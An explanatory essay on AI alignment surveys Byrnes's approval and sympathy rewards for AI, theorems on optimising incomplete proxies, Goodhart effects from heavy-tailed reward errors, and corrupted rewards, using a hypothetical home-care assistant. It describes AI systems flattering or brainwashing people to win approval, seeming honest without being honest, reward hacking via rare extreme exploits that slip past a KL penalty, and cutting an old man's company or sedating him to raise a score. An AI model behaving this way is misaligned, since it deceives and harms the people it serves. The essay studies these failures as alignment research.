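*Social drives 2* traces much behaviour to this reward, including helping others, seeking credit, avoiding blame, and conforming to the norms of people one admires. In its account of pride, imagining an admirer's reaction yields a faint version of the reward, so people get into the habit of picturing themselves through others' eyes, perhaps 10,000 times a day by Byrnes's guess. They come to want to be the sort of person their friends would admire, and this can restrain them even when nobody is watching.

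Without that restraint, Approval Reward leads to approval-seeking. Byrnes expects a machine that wants people to be pleased with its answers in the short term to flatter and persuade them. One that wants them to be pleased in the long run would be worse, since it could secure their approval by taking control and brainwashing them. The value function learns to favor approval over honest work because an expression of approval is present every time somebody approves of the machine, while honest work is present only some of the time. Byrnes also suspects that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how the machine comes across directly affects what the other person does next.

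He argues for combining the two rewards because each supplies something the other lacks. Sympathy makes the system care how people fare, while approval, through pride and respect for norms, limits what the system will do to them. People seem to work roughly this way. They feel some pull towards making an unhappy friend happy by force, but nearly all of them resist it.

Byrnes also argues that a workable mixture should exist. An extremely weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and an extremely strong one would overwhelm every other motive, so some strength in between should have an effect without overwhelming the rest. The argument is weak, because the change from negligible to overwhelming might be abrupt, and a strength that is safe in a machine that can only talk might be far too great in one that can invent drugs. Byrnes accepts that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows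 the right setting.

Byrnes sets out his other doubts as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suggests that people are honest largely because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone finding out. A superintelligence could devise lies whose discovery was practically inconceivable, so this restraint would disappear. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind it, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting his picture of himself as an honest person. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they have no way of brainwashing. Byrnes thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer has set them up correctly.

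A second worry is that a machine might respect social norms while gradually changing them, until strapping people to tables became normal. The optimist answers that a machine with foresight would notice the drift and disapprove. That may be so, but it assumes the machine's drive to respect norms gives as much weight to the distant future as its drive for pleasure does.

These doubts have led Byrnes to look for pride with a different origin. A person may take pride in knowing about wine because friends they admire value it, or because they loved wine first and came to admire others who shared the taste. He prefers the second kind of pride for machines. A machine with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire clear thinking, and then take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they do not want to hear it. He calls this his favourite plan, though he expects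 it to fail.

The evidence for the model as a whole is thin. Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the predictors as well established, but describes his account of particular social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval could explain why people keep punishing those who break norms, but not how the practice started. Byrnes replied that quarrels over ordinary conflicts of interest could have started it, through a mechanism he had not yet worked out in detail.

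In a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), a reader raises a more basic objection, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and not from innate drives. The reader points out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering without objecting. Byrnes's model can account for this because it allows people not to see a slave as a person or a friend. But since the model fits both compassion and its absence, independent evidence is needed to predict which will occur. If the reader is right, copying the drives without the culture would not be enough to reproduce human morality.

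### Whether the labels should keep changing

If engineers find labels that work, they must then decide whether the system should keep learning from them, and *Notes* presents this as a dilemma. If the system keeps adjusting its reactions to fit labels such as "he is content" or "that was honest", it will fit them more and more closely, even where they are mistaken. Eventually a new drug or device creates a situation in which a label no longer means what the engineers intended, and the system learns to want that situation.

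The alternative is to stop using reward to adjust the system's wants while they still look good. But the system has to keep learning facts to be useful, and new facts change the concepts its wants depend on. Suppose the home-care assistant learned that company was good for the old man when "company" meant visits from his daughter and his neighbours. Some years later, a program can imitate the daughter on the telephone. What the assistant learned doesn't settle whether a call from the program is company, and if the assistant decides that it is, no further reward will correct it.

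*Perils* argues that people tend to underestimate this second danger. Someone deciding whether a strange future arrangement counts as "human flourishing" will picture it and notice how they feel about it. The phrase seems to extend smoothly to new cases because the person's own reactions guide the judgment. A machine without those reactions has only the associations it has already learned, and these can conflict. Byrnes's example concerns corrigibility, roughly a machine's disposition to help people and accept their corrections. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might fit some of that word's associations and conflict with others.

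At that time Byrnes was more hopeful about selectively pausing learning. *Perils* asks why he would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his wife a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know. A machine punished only when caught would learn from each undetected offence to attempt a bigger one. Byrnes, by contrast, would feel bad whenever he thought about the aliens. He argued that this feeling lasts partly because the circuit behind it learns only when people are physically present, so getting away with harm to distant strangers does not wear it down. Leaving a system's wants partly unadjusted, which he called "under-sculpting", therefore seemed to be part of what makes people kind.

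*Notes* stands by the details of that case but withdraws the general lesson. Under-sculpting alone produces things like phobias and an aversion to risk. Someone with a phobia of spiders feels alarm just thinking of one, the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, and thousands of harmless encounters may fail to correct it. A person is kind to the aliens because the reward depends on the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing learning therefore can't repair a bad signal, though it can preserve a good one.

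Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable and notes that human societies face it too. He tentatively favors mostly letting the learning continue, as people do throughout their lives. To try to postpone the worst of the danger, he would have an early system think about the risks of advanced AI and advise people, without acting on the world itself. He would also rely on the system to foresee changes in its own values and guard the ones that matter to it. Neither precaution is secure, and Byrnes concedes that hard philosophical thinking alone could upset a system's concepts. A system that can foresee changes in its values will also guard bad values as readily as good ones.

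### Animal drives as proxies for fitness

*Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on how agents learn values from social reward, says that natural selection has probably shaped rewards to produce adaptive behaviour in many environments. On that view, an animal's drives are proxies for fitness, which is roughly its success in leaving descendants, and not for welfare, which is the designer's target. The two can conflict. For example, pain that keeps a hare from running on an injured leg may save its life while making it miserable.

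An animal cannot sense its own fitness, so its drives respond to things that usually correlate with it, such as sweetness, warmth or the sight of a spider. *Social drives 1* notes that genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that is out of sight. If only the sight of the spider triggered punishment, an animal could stop the punishment by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this because the belief that a spider is nearby can also trigger the punishment. The same mechanism lets a person grieve for a friend who is far away.

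Animal studies also supply some of the evidence for Byrnes's model. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) claims that rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can direct innate social reactions. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they were friendly with. Byrnes admits that these results don't require a circuit as elaborate as his, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. That would be a much cruder proxy, and a recording of squeaks might satisfy it.

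Addiction is a well-known failure of an animal drive. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps animals learn by strengthening whatever behaviour led to an unexpectedly good result. Cocaine raises dopamine without the food or company that would normally do so, and this strengthens the behaviour that obtained the drug. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza treat such cases as examples of a general pattern they also find in economics and ecology. They argue that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

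Selection on a proxy strengthens anything that raises it, whether or not the goal benefits, so a behaviour that raises the proxy more easily by ignoring the goal will tend to spread. This pressure does not make failure certain, and John and his co-authors stress that the failure is often only partial. Several things limit it in animals. Hunger, fear and fatigue compete with any single craving, and substances as potent as refined cocaine do not occur in the wild. Over many generations, animals whose drives lead them too far from the goal also leave fewer descendants, which corrects the drives.

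That last safeguard is slow, and it protects only fitness. An artificial carer would have nothing similar unless its designers kept checking the results and replacing the drives that failed. The general argument also does not show how quickly a given proxy will fail, which depends on how readily the system can find the easier behaviour.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with responses from other researchers, one of which applied the argument to animal welfare science. The problem there is similar to the home-care assistant's, because animals cannot fill in a questionnaire and inspectors have to rely on outward signs. Pigs that are bored or crowded tend to bite one another's tails, so a count of bitten tails is a reasonable sign of poor welfare. A farmer can lower the count by giving the pigs straw to root in, but also by cutting their tails short soon after birth, which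 hurts the piglets and leaves them just as bored.

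## What happens to welfare that the proxy leaves out

Counting pigs' bitten tails does not measure the boredom that made them bite. Any practical proxy for human welfare will have similar gaps. Russell (2014) warned informally in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

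Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this idea mathematically and asked when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off. Neth keeps their model but replaces the condition that their main result depends on.

### Why omitted features fall to their lowest values

In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a numerical value. Welfare rises whenever one feature rises and the rest stay the same. Each feature has a minimum value, and raising any feature uses up limited resources, so only some states are feasible. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on some of the features and increases with each of them. The proxy is the system's only connection to welfare, and the system moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

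Neth works through a case with two features, x and y. Welfare is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Suppose x is the old man's comfort, which the home-care assistant's camera can detect, and y is his company, which it cannot. The proxy is therefore x alone. Each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before, so welfare is highest when x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64.

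If the man starts with 3 units of each, his welfare is 6 and the assistant is using 16 of its 20 units of resources. It can spend the other 4 on comfort without taking anything away from him. After that, it can raise comfort only by cutting company. The model does not say which route a system will take, but this is a natural one:

| Stage | Comfort (the proxy) | Company | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
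| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of company cut | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units cut | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All company cut | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while welfare rises once and then falls. Removing the last unit of company adds only 0.08 units of comfort, but a system that maximises comfort will still remove it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem extends this result to any number of features: if the system settles in a state where the proxy is at its maximum, every omitted feature is at its floor. Suppose one omitted feature were still above its floor. The system could lower that feature slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it, and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

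This proof makes no assumption about how welfare depends on the features, so, as Neth points out, it also applies to proxies that merely correlate with welfare. If welfare depends only on company and the proxy depends only on comfort, maximising the proxy still reduces company to its minimum, even if comfortable people had plenty of company beforehand.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four aims: advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and community well-being. They count all four equally but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. They repeat the calculation for every possible pair of aims, and the total always ends below its starting level. This shows that the pattern in the model does not depend on an unlucky choice of proxy. But because the results are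 calculated rather than measured on a real website, they are little evidence of how common the pattern is.

The theorem depends on the proxy rewarding ever higher values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Russell's claim is less obvious when variables only have to reach certain plausible values. An assistant that must keep the bedroom at 20 degrees has no reason to take resources from anything else once the room is at that temperature. But if its reward depends on how certain it is of hitting 20 degrees, it is maximising again, because it could always increase that certainty by spending more, for example on a spare boiler.

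The model also assumes that the system gives no weight to welfare beyond the proxy, which may be too pessimistic. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses a system that keeps some of the designer's goal and divides a fixed amount of effort between tasks. It builds on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones. In Wang and Huang's model, the system typically gives unmeasured tasks too little effort without always abandoning them.

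Suppose two tasks matter equally, each produces the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designer rewards only one of them, at its true value. If the reward and the designer's real goal influence the system equally, the rewarded task gets 80% of the effort and the other gets 20%, although an even split would be best. As the real goal's influence approaches zero, so does the unrewarded task's share, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

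Wang and Huang also argue that the gap grows as a system gains tools, because designers must check both how well it uses each tool and how it combines them. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 20 tools create 210. Designers are unlikely to keep up, so the share they measure shrinks. The count seems right, but it is a poor guide to how much welfare is at stake. For example, how an assistant combines the telephone with the medicine cabinet could matter far more than how it combines the telephone with the thermostat.

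### When the omission does serious harm

Welfare can be at its maximum even when an omitted feature is at its minimum. Neth gives an example in which the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, welfare is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives y = 5, x = 0 and welfare of 10, the highest possible. This happens because each unit of resources adds twice as much welfare when it goes to y as when it goes to x.

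Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy would eventually do severe harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. It requires that, for any level of welfare u, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and have welfare of at least u, ignoring the floors, is closed (it contains its own boundary) and bounded (it does not extend forever in any direction). Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either unachievable or worse than u. According to the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research in the field, this holds if each feature brings diminishing returns that eventually shrink to nothing, the resources it uses and the benefit it brings don't depend on the other features, and each unit of it always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

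Their second theorem is that Compactness holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy and any welfare level u, maximising the proxy eventually brings welfare down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with welfare of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Starting from that state, the system can lower an omitted feature, if its floor permits, and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The proxy value is then higher than in any state with welfare of at least u, so a system that maximises the proxy must end up below u.

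The two-feature case satisfies Compactness, and lowering the floor on company illustrates the theorem. Comfort can never exceed about 4.32, however little company the man has. Suppose company could fall to −10, which might represent constant hostility from everyone around him. Maximising comfort would then leave him with welfare of about −5.7, and lowering the floor further would reduce his welfare by roughly the same amount as the drop.

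Neth has two objections to relying on this theorem. One is that the lowest level a feature can reach may not be very low. If the man starts with 2 units of each feature, his welfare is 4, and maximising comfort raises it to 4.25 even though compactness holds, because company cannot fall below zero. A reviewer had made a similar point in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), taking the theorem to mean roughly that an optimising agent can do arbitrarily badly if it can reach arbitrarily bad states.

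The other objection is that Compactness rules out any measure of welfare that has a lower limit. If welfare can never fall below some level, every feasible state meets that level, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the floors are ignored. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every state as before. The best state is the same and the system still cuts all the man's company, but Compactness no longer holds, which shows how little the lower limit has to do with the danger. Philosophers can reasonably ask whether a life could be infinitely bad, but a designer should not have to answer that question to predict that an assistant will neglect somebody.

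### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that apply to particular proxies and do not require unlimited harm. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds when every feasible state with maximum welfare has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The first theorem shows that maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their floors, so it cannot maximise welfare when Minimal Balance holds.

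Minimal Balance is fairly easy to accept. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed amount of resources, with nobody present to speak for the omitted ones. Under Minimal Balance, the best agreement would still give something to at least one of those absent. The condition requires only that some states are best, not that there is a scale of welfare or even a ranking of all the other states.

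But failing to reach the best state is a mild criticism, since hardly any policy reaches it. The Actual Balance condition uses the starting point as the comparison instead. It holds when some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, and it requires only a ranking of states from worse to better.

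Minimal Balance holds in the two-feature case wherever the man starts, because the best state includes about 3.32 units of company. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on where he starts. Without company, his welfare can reach at most 4.25. That is less than he has when he starts with 3 units of each feature, so Actual Balance holds there, but more than he has when he starts with 2 units of each, so it fails there. The same assistant and camera would therefore harm a man who was already doing well and slightly help one who had been neglected. A trial among neglected people could give a good result that would not carry over to others.

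Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, because the condition is already that losing the omitted feature would make things worse. The theorem adds only that the system will remove that feature. The condition is still useful, because the designer can ask of each thing the proxy leaves out whether the man would be worse off than he is today if he had as little of it as possible, however comfortable he became. The answer is almost certainly yes for his heart tablets, probably yes for the company of other people, and may well be no for the houseplants in the hall. Someone who knows him can judge this without putting a number on his welfare.

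### Proxy loss and the price of better measurement

When numbers are available, Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the welfare of the best possible state minus the welfare of the state that maximises the proxy. In the two-feature case it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the welfare of the starting state minus the welfare of the state that maximises the proxy. It is about 1.75 for the man who starts with 3 units of each feature and about −0.25, a small gain, for the man who starts with 2. Actual loss cannot exceed ideal loss, because no starting state has higher welfare than the best possible state.

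A positive ideal loss can matter even when the actual loss is negative. If comfort and company both start at 2 units, the assistant could use its spare resources to raise comfort to 4 while leaving company at 2, bringing the man's welfare to 6. If it kept maximising comfort, his welfare would fall to 4.25, erasing most of that gain. Comparing only the start with the end would make the proxy look mildly beneficial.

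Neth uses ideal loss to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Suppose the effort of finding out what matters to the man and maximising it is equivalent to losing c units of welfare. That leaves 6.64 − c, compared with 4.25 from maximising the proxy, so better measurement is worthwhile if c is less than the ideal loss of about 2.4.

The test compares only paying with using the proxy, but a designer can also choose not to optimise. If c is 2, the test recommends paying, which leaves a man who started with 3 units of each feature with 4.64. He already had 6, so the designer should have done nothing. For him, paying beats both alternatives only if c is less than about 0.64. For the man who started at 4, using the proxy is better than doing nothing, so the limit on c is still 2.4.

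The test is also hard to apply, because calculating the ideal loss requires knowing the best state, which the designer could not measure. Costs and losses must also be on the same scale. On Neth's alternative scale from 0 to 1, the ideal loss is only about 0.013, even though the assistant does the same thing. In practice, designers will more often decide whether to measure one extra feature, such as the man's company. They then need to compare the cost with the reduction in proxy loss, which may be much smaller than the whole loss.

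### Protecting the omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the loss. One is to stop the system from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. If the assistant had to keep the old man's social contact at its starting level, it could not make him more comfortable by cutting visits, and every gain in the proxy would be a gain in welfare. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the world changes by itself. A system would have to keep cutting a growing tree to hold it at a constant height. Similarly, an assistant that had to keep his social life constant might turn away a new friend.

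The other way is to change the proxy regularly. At 4 units of comfort and 2 of company, a small amount of resources produces four times as much company as comfort, so the designer should switch the proxy to company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designer always chooses the features that currently yield the most welfare for the resources spent, welfare will keep rising until the features are too evenly matched for that choice to help. The system must also waste nothing and move slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If it could be wasteful, it might destroy an omitted feature for a trivial gain, and in the worst case the designer could do no better than switch the system off immediately. In theory, the designer can reach the best state by combining both methods, building each new proxy from the features that yield the most and the least welfare for the resources spent.

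Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each contributes to welfare, and that a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are only expensive to measure. A social worker who visits once a month, for example, could tell whether the man had become isolated, and the designer could then change the proxy.

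### What the model does not cover

The model assumes that lowering any feature frees resources. In economics, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. The theorem can fail when tasks are strong complements. If an hour with his daughter leaves the man so cheerful that it saves the assistant two hours of coaxing, cutting her visits frees no resources, and an assistant that maximises comfort will encourage them. Some omitted parts of welfare may be safe for this reason, but only while the system has no way to produce the same cheerfulness with fewer resources.

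In the model, the system also has complete control over the features. A reviewer objected in 2020 that this assumed an AI that could carry out arbitrary tasks, which no existing system could do. If the daughter visits regardless of what the assistant does, company will not fall to zero. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, roughly an average over what might happen, and the theorems still hold. But averages do not show which things happen together. If the old man has visitors on half his days and feels well on half, it matters a great deal to him whether they are the same days.

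The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon welfare starts to fall. Welfare might improve for years first, or it might begin falling on the first day. The timing depends on how the particular system searches for improvements, and a designer who plans to replace the assistant next year would need to know it.

Finally, the proxy in the model perfectly measures the features it includes. It can omit features but cannot be noisy, so the designer cannot use the model to choose between the noisy detector and the sedation-blind one.

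## Rare large errors against frequent small ones

Besides leaving parts of welfare out, real signals misjudge the parts they measure. The simplest way to study this is to write the proxy as welfare plus an error:

U = V + X,

where U is the proxy score, V is welfare and X is the error. Suppose the home-care assistant drafts several plans for the old man's day, obtains a score for each, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The more plans it compares, the stronger the optimisation pressure.

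### What the highest score selects

Suppose the plans' welfare follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution to each plan. Welfare and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score, and a plan that scores 4 has an expected welfare of 2. If the errors had three times the variance of welfare, that plan's expected welfare would be 1. In both cases, comparing more plans still raises the expected welfare of the highest-scoring one.

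A scorer might instead be exactly right about an average of 999 plans in 1,000 and overrate the rest by 100 to 1,000 units each, whatever their welfare.

| Plans compared | Noisy scorer: winner's score | Noisy scorer: winner's expected welfare | Mostly exact scorer: chance of an overrated plan | Mostly exact scorer: winner's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
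| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

With 10 plans the mostly exact scorer is clearly better. With 10,000 it is useless, because an overrated plan almost certainly wins and its welfare is no better than average. The noisy scorer gets 71% of the welfare that a perfect scorer would, however many plans there are, while the mostly exact one gets all of it unless an overrated plan turns up. The chance that none turns up falls to 71% at about 350 plans, so the two scorers are level there and the noisy one is better beyond that.

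The designer would not have seen the problem by measuring average accuracy. The mostly exact scorer has an average error of 0.55 units, compared with 0.80 for the noisy scorer, and testing it on 200 plans would reveal no errors about four times in five. When a scorer is used to select plans, its reliability depends on its largest errors, which an ordinary test may miss.

The result also depends on the errors varying in size. If every overrated plan were overrated by exactly 500 units, the assistant would choose the best of the roughly ten such plans among 10,000, with a welfare of about 1.5. When the sizes vary widely, the assistant chooses the plan with the largest error, regardless of its effect on the man's welfare.

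Developers use the same procedure with language models. They generate n answers, score each with a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), and keep the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, as n grows, real performance commonly rises at first and then falls. Using several reward models together reduces the fall but does not eliminate it.

### Light tails and heavy tails

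The two scorers differ in the tails of their error distributions, which describe how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Errors that follow a power law have heavy tails, unlike normally distributed errors, which have light ones. Under one such law, doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, however large it already is.

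Suppose a plan scores 10. If welfare and error are both normal, the most likely explanation is 5 units of each, because two fairly large values are much more probable than one enormous value. If the error instead follows the power law, the most likely explanation is an ordinary plan with an error of about 10, because an error above 10 is only eight times rarer than an error above 5, while welfare near 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than welfare near 0.

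Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this reasoning into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider the expected welfare of options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Both of the following results assume that the errors are independent of welfare. If the errors' tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than welfare's, expected welfare returns to its average before selection. If the errors' tail is light enough and welfare has no upper bound, expected welfare grows without limit.

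"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed case, because people end up no worse off than they would be without any optimisation. But they miss all the gains that milder selection would have brought.

Those theorems describe a limit, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective a designer can safely be. They measure the proxy's quality by its correlation with the goal, ρ, across all options. When the goal is spread evenly over a fixed range and independent errors follow a power law, they warn against selecting a smaller top fraction than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1). A designer can then select about the top half of options with a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% with 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal and errors are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 allows far more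 selection, down to about one option in 50 billion.

Under the power law, the proxy can be negatively correlated with welfare among the highest-scoring options. A plan with low welfare needs a larger error to pass a high threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds a large minimum tends to do so by an amount proportional to that minimum. The worst plans above the threshold therefore tend to have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does harm, as distinct from the weak form, in which it is useless.

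For log-normal errors, whose tails are heavy but lighter than a power law's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in their computations that the goal rose, fell and then rose again as optimization of the proxy increased, but they doubt that this result is numerically reliable. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers log-normal errors, so the goal must eventually return to the average after any second rise.

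### Why a penalty for change may not help

Developers who train language models on human ratings know that the reward is imperfect, so they penalise the model for departing from its reference policy. The usual penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)],

where Q(y) is the probability of output y under the reference policy and P(y) is its probability after training. The hope is that a system which behaves much as before will stay where the proxy is reliable.

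Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. Suppose the scorer overrates the assistant's ordinary behaviour by more than t units on one day in t³, so an error above 1,000 units occurs once in a billion days. If training makes the assistant produce such an error on one day in 100 and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged, its average score rises by about 10, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the assistant instead produces an error above 1,000,000 units on one day in 100,000, its average score rises as much and the divergence drops to about 0.0003.

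A system can therefore earn any average proxy reward with almost no penalty by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. Welfare hardly improves because the system's behaviour has hardly changed. This is not possible with light-tailed errors, because a small divergence permits only a small rise in the average proxy reward. If light-tailed errors are also independent of welfare, gradually relaxing the penalty raises welfare without limit.

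The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow large, which could still allow real improvement. They also note that putting a ceiling on the reward prevents this particular failure. But if all sufficiently bad days also receive the same minimum score, the assistant has no reason to prevent the worst of them. Some penalties other than KL divergence do come with guarantees.

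Picking the best of n plans restrains a system differently, because it can make any plan at most n times more likely, whereas the assistant in the example made an extreme error ten million times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n avoids the severe version of the failure for a class of moderately heavy tails, where the winning plan's score grows only as a power of log n. The class excludes power laws, and a bound on the winning plan's score does not guarantee that the plan is any good.

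### When errors depend on welfare

The errors discussed so far fall on good and bad plans alike. The sedative is a worse case, because the scorer overrates a plan that harms the man. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which errors that depend on the goal in this way make optimisation infinitely bad for it. At every level of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but their tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. A designer who checked the average and spread of the errors separately for good, middling and terrible days would find nothing wrong. Selection would still favour terrible days, because the largest errors occur on them. The harm can be infinite only if welfare has no lower limit, but it could still be severe if the limit is very low.

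Dependence can do harm even when every distribution is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, picking the best of n helps at first and then does harm. The turning point is roughly

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

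If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.25 larger, n* is about 3,000. If it is 0.5 larger, n* is about 7, although the approximation is crude for numbers that small. The formula isn't specific to mathematics, so it could apply to plans that do or do not serve the old man. But to estimate the averages and standard deviations, a designer would have to know which plans had served him.

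Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high proxy threshold m, the expected goal is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half from the opening calculation. They show that the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, welfare can fall as the proxy rises, as it does with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, where the fraction is −¼. That proxy would already correlate negatively with welfare under the reference policy, so an ordinary test should expose it.

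In their other case, errors follow a power law and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Maximising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the expected value of the goal is about 1/100 under one power law and about 1/10,000 under a much lighter-tailed one. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a lighter tail is not always safer.

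Dependence between errors and true quality may also explain results from real systems. Earlier experiments found that training against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. In theory, there would be no such decline if their errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the features that produce the largest errors are undesirable.

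Kwa and colleagues warn that weaker conditions than independence also fail. In their counterexample, errors are normally distributed with mean zero for plans of ordinary welfare (between −1 and 1), and the scorer is exactly right about every other plan. The very highest scores still go to ordinary plans. Kwa and colleagues put the resulting welfare at 0, but it tends to 1, because plans near the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors to reach a very high score. Either way, welfare stops rising, whereas independent errors would let it rise without limit.

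### A few corrupted states

An error need not be enormous to do serious harm if the system can exploit it repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues model true and observed rewards as numbers between 0 and 1 that differ only in certain "corrupt" states. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth would.

If corruption can take any form, no agent can do much better than the worst agent. An agent can do almost as badly even when only two states are corrupt and the environment is otherwise easy. For example, suppose a scorer rates 100 daily routines with true rewards from 0.01 to 1. If it swaps the scores of the best and worst routines and reports the other 98 correctly, an agent that maximises observed reward settles into the worst routine and loses 0.99 every day compared with the best. With n routines and rewards from 1/n to 1,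 the daily loss is 1 − 1/n.

An agent that aims for true reward, and treats the scores only as evidence of it, can fail just as badly. It receives the same scores whether or not the scorer has swapped the scores of two routines, so it may choose the wrong one. This is a worst-case result, and the errors could fall where they do less harm. But an agent that seeks out high scores can't rely on this, because some of the scores it finds will be inflated.

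Richer feedback can help an agent overcome corrupt rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt reward against. Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports, the majority must be right because at most q can be corrupt. The agent's average regret then tends to zero.

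The old man's daughter, for example, could read an account of a day under sedation and judge it from her own home, where the drug does not affect what she sees. Everitt and colleagues favour occasional, careful human evaluations like this, along with stories that show what people value. Learning from a supervisor's actions is less secure, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states.

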